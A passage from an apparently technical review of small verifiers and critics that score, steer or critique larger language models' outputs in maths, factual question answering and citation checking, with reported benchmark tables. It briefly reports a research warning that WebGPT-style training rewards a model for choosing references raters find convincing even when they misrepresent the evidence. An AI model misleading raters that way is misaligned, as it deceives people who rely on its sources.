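Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with little training. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write checks of solutions whose steps people had already labelled, and kept only the checks whose verdicts matched the labels. They then trained verifiers of several sizes on 1,000 of these checks, which covered about 8,000 steps. The smallest verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points on F1, a score out of 100 that measures how well a verifier finds flawed solutions without raising false alarms.

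The discriminative verifiers in the comparison were trained on about 712,000 step labels from the same collection. The 14-billion-parameter generative verifier still detected mistakes better than its discriminative counterpart. It also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on a set of science questions and 4.5 points on programming problems.

Written verdicts can therefore make up for a shortage of labels, but they require extra computation for every answer. The 14-billion-parameter verifier typically used between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per check. This may be worthwhile for a system that handles a few difficult problems, while a discriminative verifier suits a system that handles many, provided that its developers can get the labels.

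### Why check the steps?

A verifier trained on final answers can give a high score to a solution whose reasoning is wrong. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested for this on 195 geometry problems that a 7-billion-parameter generator had answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. For each problem, they took a solution with the right answer that their 7-billion-parameter verifier had scored highly, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each step followed from the given facts. GPT-5.4 accepted 12 of the 195 solutions and rejected 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. GPT-5.4 may have been too strict in some cases, since about 12% of its rejections depended on details of the diagram that the written description didn't specify.

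However, checking the steps would not have helped much with choosing an answer. GPT-5.4 also rejected all 195 of the wrong-answer solutions that Yue and Qu gave it for comparison, so in most cases right and wrong solutions received the same verdict. When nearly every solution contains a bad step, a strict step verifier has little basis for preferring one to another. It is more useful when the reasoning itself has to be sound, as in a proof.

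### Where step labels come from

Process reward models need a label for every step, which is much harder to get than a label for the final answer. Uesato and colleagues paid people to find the first wrong step in each solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) and published the labels as PRM800K, which Khalifa and colleagues later used.

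*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. Suppose the latest step in a partial solution to the kennel problem is that the shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day. A model writes eight different endings from there. If six of them reach the correct answer, 147, the step is labelled 0.75. This method needs only the final answer to each problem, but it takes a lot of computation because every step of every training solution needs its own set of endings.

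Labels made this way measure the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which the token-level verifier of 2021 also learned to estimate. A wrong step can therefore get a high label if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can get a low label if the next part of the problem is too hard.

*Math-Shepherd* also tested verifiers and generators of different sizes. A large verifier improved a small generator's results considerably, but a smaller verifier judging a larger generator's answers did worse than a plain majority vote. The small verifiers in *TinyGSM* did help larger generators, but only compared with a single answer.

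### Steering a search

Beam search is a common way to guide a generator with step scores. The system keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, for example four. The generator writes several possible next steps for each, the verifier scores the results, and the system keeps the four with the highest scores. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

Khalifa and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter generative verifier to guide a 3-billion-parameter generator in this way on 100 problems from MATH-500. The generator produced more correct answers than it did with a discriminative verifier of the same size, even though that verifier had trained on about ninety times as many labels.

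A much larger difference in size is possible when the aim is to match people's preferences. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, steered large models with scores from a pair of small ones, without any step labels. One of the small models had been through preference training, which makes the kinds of answer that people like more probable, and the other had not. The score of a piece of text is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two models give it:

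score = log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the untrained model)

If the trained model gives the next word a 2% chance and the untrained model gives it 1%, that word adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. Because the score is a sum over words, it can also be computed for unfinished text, and the mathematics of preference training implies that a high score halfway through is a sign of a good final result.

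In one example, the task is to write a favourable film review. The system has two openings, "My wife and I really" and "My wife and I indeed", and samples two continuations of each. "Like the fun story" scores 5.1 and "liked the nice play" scores 4.7, while "hate the boring plot" and "found it too long" score below 1. The search drops the two negative continuations and continues from the other two.

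Zhou, Liu and colleagues first used a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models to steer generators of 774 million to 8 billion parameters in writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. On summaries, the search beat best-of-16 using the same scores and almost matched training the large models directly. Most of the large models were already better at summarising than the small trained model guiding them.

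They then used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer larger ones on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 varied requests. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, chose each generator's answers over its own, after an adjustment for length.

| Generator | Win rate alone (%) | Win rate with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 16.2 | 19.1 |
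| Llama 3, 8 billion | 22.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 (size not published) | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The small trained model won only about 10% of the time when it answered by itself, so its answers were much worse than those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 it improved. Judging which of two answers people would prefer evidently takes less ability than writing a good answer.

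These gains are in style and helpfulness, as judged by another model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works on tasks with right and wrong answers, and the results from *Math-Shepherd* give reason to doubt that it does. A small model can learn that people like clear, polite answers without being able to follow the arguments in them.

The search settings also mattered, particularly how soon the search discarded alternatives. When a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 wrote summaries, each round produced 16 continuations, regardless of how many texts were kept. Keeping only the best text after each round gave an average quality score of −0.20, while keeping the best eight gave 1.01.

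### How much step checking could achieve

In theory, a good step verifier can make a weak generator reliable. If a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time, it produces a correct solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. With a verifier that checks only whole answers, the generator would therefore write over 10,000 steps on average to get a correct solution. With a perfect step verifier, which rejects each bad step as it appears, it would need about 20.

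However, the verifier's mistakes add up over the steps. With the example verifier from earlier sections (a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%), each accepted step has a 75% chance of being right, so ten accepted steps in a row have a 5.6% chance of all being right. That is over fifty times the generator's chance without a verifier, but still low. If the FPR were 1%, the chance would be about 90%.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for a verifier that learns from its mistakes. The generator must have some minimum chance of writing a correct next step, and the system may say "I don't know" when the verifier keeps rejecting its attempts. The share of wrong solutions then depends on how often the verifier accepts a bad step. Rejecting good steps mostly makes the system slower or more likely to say "I don't know". The result sets no condition on the verifier's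 size, but it assumes that some verifier of the chosen type could judge every step correctly, which may not hold for a small model.

Training a verifier never to accept a bad step can make learning very slow. Suppose a verifier has to work out which of 1,000 possible rules separates good steps from bad ones. If it may never accept a bad step, it could wrongly reject up to 999 good steps while learning. Results from Balcan and colleagues imply that allowing a single false acceptance reduces the maximum to 44 mistakes in total, and allowing eight reduces it to 9.

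They also prove that a step verifier may need to train on the partial solutions that result from its own decisions. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a good step and the generator responds with a strange one. If the verifier was trained only on records of an expert checking the generator, its training data would not include that response, because the expert would have accepted the good step. The verifier might then accept the strange step. In the worst case, training on the verifier's own interactions lowers the false acceptance rate by a factor that grows with the complexity of the rules it has to learn.

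### Reading the generator's internal state

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it uses to predict what comes next. Some verifiers read these activations instead of the text, such as the 20-million-parameter verifier in the paper by Fadeeva and colleagues.

The verifier in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* is simpler still. After the generator finishes a solution, the system adds a short question asking whether the solution is correct. A single linear layer then computes a score as a learned weighted sum of the activations at the last token. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, has 3,584 activations per token, so the added layer has only about 3,600 parameters. It was trained on 16 marked solutions to each of about 7,300 competition problems.

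The layer's size understates what the verifier can do, because its input activations come from all 7 billion parameters of the generator. A separate 3,600-parameter verifier that took the text as input could do almost nothing.

This design saves memory and time. A phone may not have room for a second model, and a separate verifier has to read every solution from the beginning, while the added layer needs only the few extra tokens of the question. However, the design works only when the developer can access the generator's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and each new generator needs a newly trained layer.

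The gain over majority vote was small. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved, averaged over repeated draws of the samples.

| Method | 2 samples | 4 samples | 6 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.0 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 72.7 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

With eight samples, the verifier scored 78.2%, which the paper describes as a 10% improvement on the baselines. That is a relative gain, and it fits only the comparison with a single answer generated by always picking the most probable next token, which scored 71.0%. Compared with majority vote, the verifier added 0.7 percentage points. It helped most with two samples, where majority vote cannot choose between answers that disagree.

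The gain may be small for the same reason that models tend to gain least from checking their own answers. If the generator has misunderstood a problem, its activations reflect the misunderstanding.

### Verifier size and training data

A developer with a limited budget can spend it on a larger verifier or on more labelled solutions. Yue and Qu compared these options for geometry, using verifiers with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Neither verifier was smaller than their 7-billion-parameter generator, but the comparison still helps show how much verifier size matters.

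The verifiers were trained on 31,701 solutions to about 3,300 geometry problems, each solution marked right or wrong by its final answer. The table shows the percentage of 184 hard problems solved with 16 samples. Every row except the first uses a verifier-weighted vote.

| Verifier | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 42.9 |
| 7 billion, trained on easy and medium problems only | 46.2 |
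| 32 billion, not trained on geometry | 47.3 |
| 7 billion, trained on problems of all difficulties | 53.4 |
| 32 billion, trained on problems of all difficulties | 57.6 |

The small trained verifier beat the large untrained one by 6 points. Yue and Qu report that geometry training adds 10 to 11 points at either size, but they seem to use a different baseline for each. The figure matches the 7-billion-parameter verifier's gain over majority vote and the 32-billion-parameter verifier's gain over the same model without training. The two baselines may be close, because no method that used the untrained 7-billion-parameter model clearly beat majority vote.

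Making the trained verifier more than four times larger added 4.2 points, or about eight problems. The gain may be real, but none of the six comparisons between individual training runs was statistically significant. For this task, at least, collecting suitable data was more worthwhile than using a larger model. Including hard problems was also important, since without them the 7-billion-parameter verifier gained only 3.3 points over majority vote.

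A larger generator is a strong alternative to both options. A 32-billion-parameter model solved 50.5% of the same problems with a single answer, 3 percentage points less than the 7-billion-parameter generator with 16 samples and a trained verifier of its own size. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of answers, the larger model's single answer takes less than a third of the compute needed to generate the 16 samples, not counting verification.

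The benefit of training also shrank on problems that differed from the training set. Yue and Qu assembled 441 harder problems, most of which a specialised geometry program had failed to solve. Majority vote solved 33.6% of them, and the trained 7-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 38.0%, although at least one of the 16 samples was correct on 68.9%.

Most of the missed opportunities were problems where the right answer was rare. When it appeared only once among the 16 samples, choosing the top-scoring solution found it 14.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the weighted vote. When it appeared at least three times, the weighted vote found it 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the top-scoring solution. Weighted voting makes a verifier more reliable on problems the generator can often solve, but less likely to select the rare correct answers that a good verifier would be most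 useful for finding.

In one experiment, Yue and Qu trained a verifier to rank solutions to 300 of the new, harder problems. Accuracy on 81 others rose from 39.5% to 44.4%, but accuracy on the original hard problems fell by 9.2 points. Mixing in three times as much of the older data kept the improvement and reduced the loss to 3.8 points.

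## Question answering: checking claims against evidence

A verifier can check a maths solution by reworking the problem, but it can't use reasoning to recover a date it never learned. For factual questions, it usually needs a source to read, because checking from memory adds little, as Song and colleagues showed on trivia questions.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GopherCite, a question-answering system built at DeepMind. Asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a few lines of the poem as evidence. The lines mention closed shops, silent streets and a New Zealand defeat, but no date. A model could detect that the quotation doesn't support the answer without any other information about the poem.

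A small model therefore has a better chance of judging a claim correctly when it has a source, because it can rely on reading rather than on what it already knows. The task is still harder than checking an answer against an answer key, because the source may be irrelevant, incomplete or wrong.

### From an answer to a verdict

Checking an answer against evidence usually takes four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, which may be whole sentences or single facts.
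2. Retrieve passages that might support each claim.
3. Have the verifier judge whether the passages support it.
4. Use the verdicts to choose among several answers, repair the unsupported claims or decline to answer.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model, gives an example of why the third step can be difficult. In an interview, one speaker says that airlines will blame both the weather and labour problems for things outside their control. Another replies that he understands about the weather but that airlines can control their labour problems. A language model summarised this as experts disagreeing with the airlines about both. The summary contains four facts, and the interview supports three. To find the unsupported one, a verifier has to check each fact separately and combine remarks from different parts of the text.

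A short text can also require many checks. In one common test, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 facts each. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography, so the amount of compute each check uses matters a great deal.

Errors accumulate in the same way. A claim normally counts as supported if any one passage supports it. If a verifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim 5% of the time for each passage, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts the claim 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of the time when there are five passages. Wrong rejections accumulate across the claims in an answer. If the verifier accepts 95% of supported claims, an answer with 30 of them passes every check only about 21% of the time.

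Detecting unsupported claims also does not necessarily improve the final answers. If none of the generator's samples is well supported, even a perfect verifier can only make the system decline to answer, and trying to repair an answer may introduce new mistakes. Most studies measure only detection, but for two early systems, people rated the answers that the verifier had chosen.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

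In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write answers that cite them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. A 175-billion-parameter generator then wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model scored them. People preferred the highest-scoring answer to a single answer from the generator 68% of the time, and to an answer that a person had written using the same browsing tool 56% of the time.

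The reward model also had 175 billion parameters, so this result is not evidence about small verifiers. But Nakano and colleagues trained reward models of other sizes too. Doubling the number of parameters made the predictions only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.8 points. At those rates, a reward model with 760 million parameters would be about 3 points less accurate than the largest one, and training it on a little over three times as many comparisons would make up the difference. The trend with size was noisy, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that a much smaller verifier would have lost little accuracy.

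GopherCite, which followed a few months later, did use a small verifier, with 7 billion parameters to the generator's 280 billion. GopherCite sends the question to Google and shows the generator one of the resulting pages at a time. The generator writes up to 64 answers, each with an exact quotation from the page shown. The verifier scores every answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The verifier learned from 33,242 pairs of answers that people had rated. Like those raters, it sees only the question, the answer and the quotation.

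The table shows the percentage of final answers that people judged both plausible and fully supported by the quotation. Natural Questions mostly has short factual answers, while ELI5 requires explanations.

| Generator's training | Natural Questions, one answer | Natural Questions, best-of-64 | ELI5, one answer | ELI5, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved examples | 50.4 | 80.0 | 36.4 | 57.9 (N = 64) |
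| Approved examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.9 (N = 16) |

Selecting answers with the small verifier added 14 to 30 points. The best result on Natural Questions is close to the 83.5% that people gave the benchmark's own answers and evidence. The tests used only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure could be off by 6 to 8 points, but the largest gains are far too big to be noise.

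This is strong evidence that a small verifier can improve a much larger model's final answers to factual questions, but some of the gain has other explanations. People judged the answers by the standards that the verifier had learned to predict, and the comparison is only with a single answer. Each sample also drew on one web page, so more samples gave the system more sources to choose from.

Reinforcement learning improved single answers but lowered the best-of-64 score on Natural Questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the samples became less varied, the same problem that led Cobbe and colleagues to stop training their generator early. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the generator trained with reinforcement learning fell as the number of samples grew, which may be a mild case of over-optimisation.

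A system can also answer "I don't know" when the verifier's score is low. When GopherCite attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest-scoring answers, the share of good answers rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5. The score was a better basis for choosing which questions to attempt than the probability that the generator assigned to its own answer.

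Declining to answer also loses good answers, however. If the system attempts all of 100 questions from Natural Questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempts only 70, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. Declining the other 30 therefore avoids about 13 bad answers but loses about 17 good ones, which is worthwhile only if bad answers do enough harm to outweigh that loss.

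### Supported but false

An answer can match its source and still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and cited a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged both answers plausible and supported.

Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit false answers. Using best-of-16, GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 59.3% of the questions, but only 22.2% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The original 280-billion-parameter model, with no search and no verifier, scored 21.2% on that second measure, so adding quotations and selection improved it by only about one point.

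One reason is that people rarely write down the obvious. Many pages repeat Red Bull's slogan that it gives you wings, but it is hard to find one stating that the drink does not make wings grow, so there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer. GopherCite did better when somebody had published a correction. For example, it correctly answered that people use all of their brains, and quoted an article debunking the claim that they use 10%.

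WebGPT's largest version gave truthful and informative answers to 54% of the questions, but it was evaluated separately from GopherCite, so the two are only roughly comparable. During its training, people were instructed to consider whether sources were trustworthy, which may have helped. Even so, it once cited an unreliable source for the claim that thinking about a wish can make it come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A verifier that reads only the chosen quotation, as GopherCite's does, cannot detect evidence that the generator left out.

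### Training a small fact-checker

The model in *MiniCheck* has 770 million parameters and does only the third step, judging whether a document supports a claim. The main difficulty in building it was finding suitable training data, because collections of real errors were mostly small and reserved for testing. GPT-4 therefore constructed training examples in which the evidence for a fact is spread over two sentences.

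Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened before a war began. One sentence gives the year the bridge opened, and another gives the year the war started. GPT-4 writes a document that supports the claim by including both facts, but doesn't state the conclusion. It then writes a second version that leaves out one of the dates and so doesn't support the claim. Training on such pairs teaches the verifier to combine information and to notice when a necessary part is missing. A second method starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time and checks which claims still have support.

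These methods produced about 14,000 examples, which were combined with 21,000 from an existing dataset for training. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported, the small model matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. It beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 percentage points. It also needed fewer model calls, because it did not require a separate step to split sentences into single facts.

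A small model trained on GPT-4's examples can match GPT-4 partly because labeling those examples was an easier task. With the missing sentence already identified, GPT-4 could check a fact against a few short statements, whereas the small model learned to predict the same label from the full document.

The test measured only detection. Nobody used the verdicts to choose or repair a larger model's answers, so the result shows that a small verifier can do the judging with little compute, but not how much the answers would improve.

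### A cheap verifier and a frontier model

A cheap verifier can still come close to frontier models at checking claims against evidence, even though those models have improved greatly since GPT-4. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. The developers have not disclosed either model's size, so "small" here can only mean cheap.

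Both models judged the same 495 claims from an expanded version of LLM-AggreFact. The third row of the table shows a cascade, which accepts Jev's verdict when Jev is confident and otherwise passes the claim to Astra. Balanced accuracy is averaged over the 11 datasets.

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy (%) | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3 | 23.2 | $0.05 |
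| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8 | 14.1 | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1 | 19.2 | $2.92 |

Jev cost 187 times less than Astra, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.6 points lower. The test had so few claims that the true difference in accuracy could be about 5 points in either direction. The difference in false acceptances is much clearer, with Jev accepting 23.2% of unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. The published counts imply that Jev also accepted more of the supported claims, 82% against 73%.

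Which verifier is better depends on how harmful it is to accept an unsupported claim compared with rejecting a supported one. If 900 of 1,000 claims are supported, Jev would accept about 23 of the 100 unsupported claims and reject about 164 of the supported ones. Astra would accept about 14 unsupported claims and reject about 239 supported ones. Astra might be preferable for a medical reference, but a search assistant that rejected about a quarter of its supported claims would be annoying to use.

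The cascade was about as accurate as Astra at a third of the price. It saved money by sending Astra only about 30% of the claims, but choosing that 30% at random worked about as well. Random selection scored 73.4% and cost $2.81, and the sample is too small to separate its score from the cascade's. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and scored 0.8 points higher, a difference that could also be due to chance.

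The weak point was that Jev's confidence did not reliably separate its correct judgments from its mistakes. Jev assigned a supported claim a higher probability than an unsupported one 87% of the time, but its confidence was higher on a correctly judged claim than on a misjudged one only 72% of the time. A cascade uses this confidence to choose which claims to pass on. If it picked out Jev's mistakes perfectly, passing on just 20% of the claims would raise balanced accuracy to 82.9%.

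Confidence was more useful for deciding when to abstain. Among the 35% of claims on which Jev was most confident, it accepted only 2.1% of the unsupported ones, but abstaining on the rest would leave 65% of claims without a verdict.

Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification, though they released their predictions and code. They instructed Astra not to write out any reasoning and did not test it without that restriction. They also tried the fact-checker from *MiniCheck*, but their copy scored so far below the other models that they suspected a fault in their set-up and left it out.

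The confidence threshold is also hard to choose. When Do Rosario and Atef picked the threshold that worked best on the test claims themselves, the cascade appeared to score 75.8% instead of 74.1%. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that adjusts its thresholds as it runs. It accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to an oracle, an expensive check that always gives the right verdict.

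Suppose the aim is to accept no more than 10% of wrong answers. Each time the oracle identifies a wrong answer, the system raises the upper threshold by 0.9 of a step if the answer scored above it, or lowers it by 0.1 of a step if the answer scored below it. These adjustments balance when 10% of wrong answers are accepted. The system also sends a few randomly chosen confident verdicts to the oracle, because it would otherwise never find confident mistakes, and gives these rare checks extra weight.

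The system also learns which of several lightweight verifiers to use. On maths, logic and factual tasks, it used less compute and was more accurate than a cascade built on either of two lightweight verifiers alone. However, its guarantees require an oracle that is always right, so they would not hold if the oracle were a frontier model that wrongly rejects a quarter of supported claims.

### Better evidence or a better model?

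A cheap verifier may do well if the system finds the right evidence for it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested this on the work of AI agents rather than on answers to questions. Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out 100 personal-assistant tasks, and people had judged whether it met 2,586 requirements.

In one task, an agent has to update a savings report, and one requirement is that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data. The verifier, SAURON, searches the finished files and the record of the agent's actions. It finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. Before SAURON can use a finding, a separate check compares it with the exact source it cites. Simple values are compared mechanically, and anything that needs interpretation goes to a model that is given only the finding and the source. SAURON then decides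 that the agent did not meet the requirement and records the evidence.

The table compares SAURON with a judge that reads only the agent's final response. The three models are from the same OpenAI family and are listed in order of price. OpenAI does not publish their sizes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a verifier finds most of the unmet requirements and raises few false alarms.

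| Model | Response only, F1 | Response only, cost | SAURON, F1 | SAURON, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.64 | $1.70 | 0.91 | $7.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | $11.41 | 0.94 | $64.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | $76.09 | 0.96 | $297.69 |

Without the evidence, paying 45 times as much for the model barely changed the score. The cheapest model with the evidence did far better than the most expensive one without it, at about a tenth of the cost. SAURON differs from the simpler judge in other ways, but the evidence seems to be the main factor. On a smaller test set, SAURON's F1 score fell by 0.15 without access to the record of the agent's actions, and by 0.03 without the separate check of each finding.

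The F1 scores understate the expensive model's advantage. SAURON wrongly passed 63 unmet requirements with Luna, the cheaper model, compared with 21 with Sol. Jev and Astra also had close overall scores, and there too the cheaper verifier let through considerably more failures.

This again measures detection. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that such verdicts could serve as rewards for training agents, but leave that to future work.

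### When small models check from memory

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise false citations in academic papers. Some false citations refer to invented papers, while others give a real paper the wrong authors, title or venue. The table shows results on 606 false and 513 genuine citations. The models had no access to a search engine or database.

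| Model | False citations flagged (%) | Genuine citations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 97.7 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 97.5 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 86.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (size not published) | 90.6 | 15.4 |

The four smaller models caught nearly all the false citations only because they flagged nearly every citation. Increasing the size from 4 to 32 billion parameters did not help. The 235-billion-parameter model did better but still flagged more than half of the genuine citations. A cascade based on confidence could not have fixed the small models' errors, because their median stated confidence was 95%.

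In practice, most citations are genuine, so false alarms create more work. If 20 of 1,000 citations are false, the smallest model would flag about 940 of the 1,000, and people would still have to check almost the whole list. Claude Opus 4.7 would flag about 170, including 18 of the 20 false ones.

The models may be flagging any paper they can't recall as fabricated. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of genuine citations in the main test, which were mostly to papers from 2021 to 2023. It flagged 75.9% of genuine citations to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent for its training data. Rewording the instructions also changed the share of genuine citations that a model flagged, by 10 to 37 percentage points in a test of four models. Kim and colleagues tested the small Qwen3 models with only one version of the instructions and didn't train them for the task, so a specialised verifier of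 the same size might do better.

A verifier with access to evidence can still misread it. Letting GPT-5.1 search three databases of academic papers raised the share of false citations it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but also raised the share of genuine citations it wrongly flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. It tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it, even though none of the databases is complete.

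The same model did much better as the second stage of a cascade. A rule-based program first compared each citation with database records and passed on only those it couldn't classify. The cascade caught 97.4% of false citations and flagged 3.9% of genuine ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on performance. They did not try a small Qwen3 model as the second stage.

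## Written critiques from a small model, and revision by a larger one

A critic comments on the generator's draft, and the generator uses the comment to write a new answer, either once or repeatedly. A comment can help even if the critic couldn't solve the problem. Suppose a generator works out the food for the kennel's dogs and answers 21 kilograms. A critic that can't multiply could still point out that the question is about a week, and the generator could then do the multiplication. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* includes a harder example. A sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the value that the sequence approaches, rounded down. The generator averaged the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010. The verifier commented that the repeated averaging leads to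 a different value, but didn't give the correct answer, 1,347.

A comment has more ways to fail than a score does. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a way of training critics for writing tasks that rewards a comment only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator follows it, and the revision is better in that respect. Revision can also spoil a draft that was already right. If p is the generator's accuracy on its first drafts, then:

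change in accuracy = (1 − p) × share of wrong drafts repaired − p × share of right drafts spoiled

Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong drafts. If half of the drafts are already correct, accuracy rises as long as revision makes fewer than 20% of the correct ones wrong. If 90% are already correct, that limit falls to about 2%. With a strong generator, the critic's comments must therefore lead to harmful revisions of correct drafts much less often.

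A generator may improve its answer even after a useless critique, because it gets a second attempt. Measuring what the critique adds requires comparing revisions of the same draft with and without it. *DeFAb* (2026) plans such an experiment.

### An early small critic

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to comment on the outputs of a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which they left unchanged. They first trained the critic to imitate example comments. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it according to how close GPT-3's revised output came to the correct one, so it learned which comments GPT-3 could use.

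The table shows results on two of their tasks, putting lists of words in alphabetical order and correcting plans for everyday activities. They scored the plans from 0 to 100 by word overlap with a correct plan.

| Comment given to GPT-3 | Lists in the right order (%) | Plans (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the answer." every time | 65.9 | 15.8 |
| From the critic after the first stage | 38.9 | 19.4 |
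| From the critic after both stages | 66.1 | 22.1 |
| Known to be correct | 75.9 | 40.7 |

GPT-3's first drafts put 63.7% of the lists in order. The fully trained critic raised this by 2.4 points, but the fixed sentence came within about 0.2 points of that result. On plans, the critic scored 6.3 points higher than the fixed sentence, so the content of its comments did matter there.

After the first stage, the critic made GPT-3 much worse at sorting. The critic had trained on lists with artificial errors, not the kind GPT-3 tended to make. GPT-3 was an even worse critic of its own lists, and revising with its own comments reduced its accuracy to 21.6%. A small trained critic can therefore be far more useful than a large untrained one.

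GPT-3 sometimes revised a plan incorrectly even when the critique was good. In one plan for a trip to the hardware store, the first step was to pay for the items. The critic pointed out that paying came before going to the store. GPT-3 moved the right step but put it in the wrong place.

### Weak critics for newer models

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests critics that were not trained to write critiques. In the main experiment, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) writes critiques of outputs from Phi-4 (14 billion). In another, Qwen3-1.7B does the same for Qwen3-8B. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, such as to use a particular format. All scores are percentages.

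| Test | Generator | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, no critic | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | Phi-4 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

With one attempt, the gain on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198. Like the two-problem gain on AIME, it could easily be luck. The gain on IFEval is much larger.

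The columns for 16 attempts show coverage, so a user would still need a way to pick the right answer. Coverage is also a poor measure for GPQA because each question has four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option on about 99% of questions (1 − 0.75^16), more than Phi-4 achieved with or without the critic. A critic that objected to every draft could therefore raise coverage just by making Phi-4 switch between options.

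Each attempt with the critic uses two answers from the generator, a draft and a revision, so we compare it with two unaided answers. On IFEval, the revised answer was right on 72.1% of the instructions, while at least one of the two unaided answers was right on 68.0%. On GPQA, however, the revised answer was right on 52.0% of the questions, while at least one of the two unaided answers was right on 62.1%.

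The main weakness is that the paper never tests the strong model revising a draft without a critique, or with its own critique. Phi-4 might have corrected many of its IFEval answers if the system had simply asked it to reread the instructions. Another of the paper's comparisons hints at this. For each question, the paper looked for the worst available critique, one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and reused it for all the drafts. Coverage with 16 attempts was still 88.0%, so about four fifths of the improvement remained.

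On GPQA, by contrast, the worst critiques removed the whole gain in coverage, and the best ones raised it to 92.4%. The paper concludes that critique quality is central. That may be right, but the best critiques were already known to have led to a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice test some may simply have named the right option.

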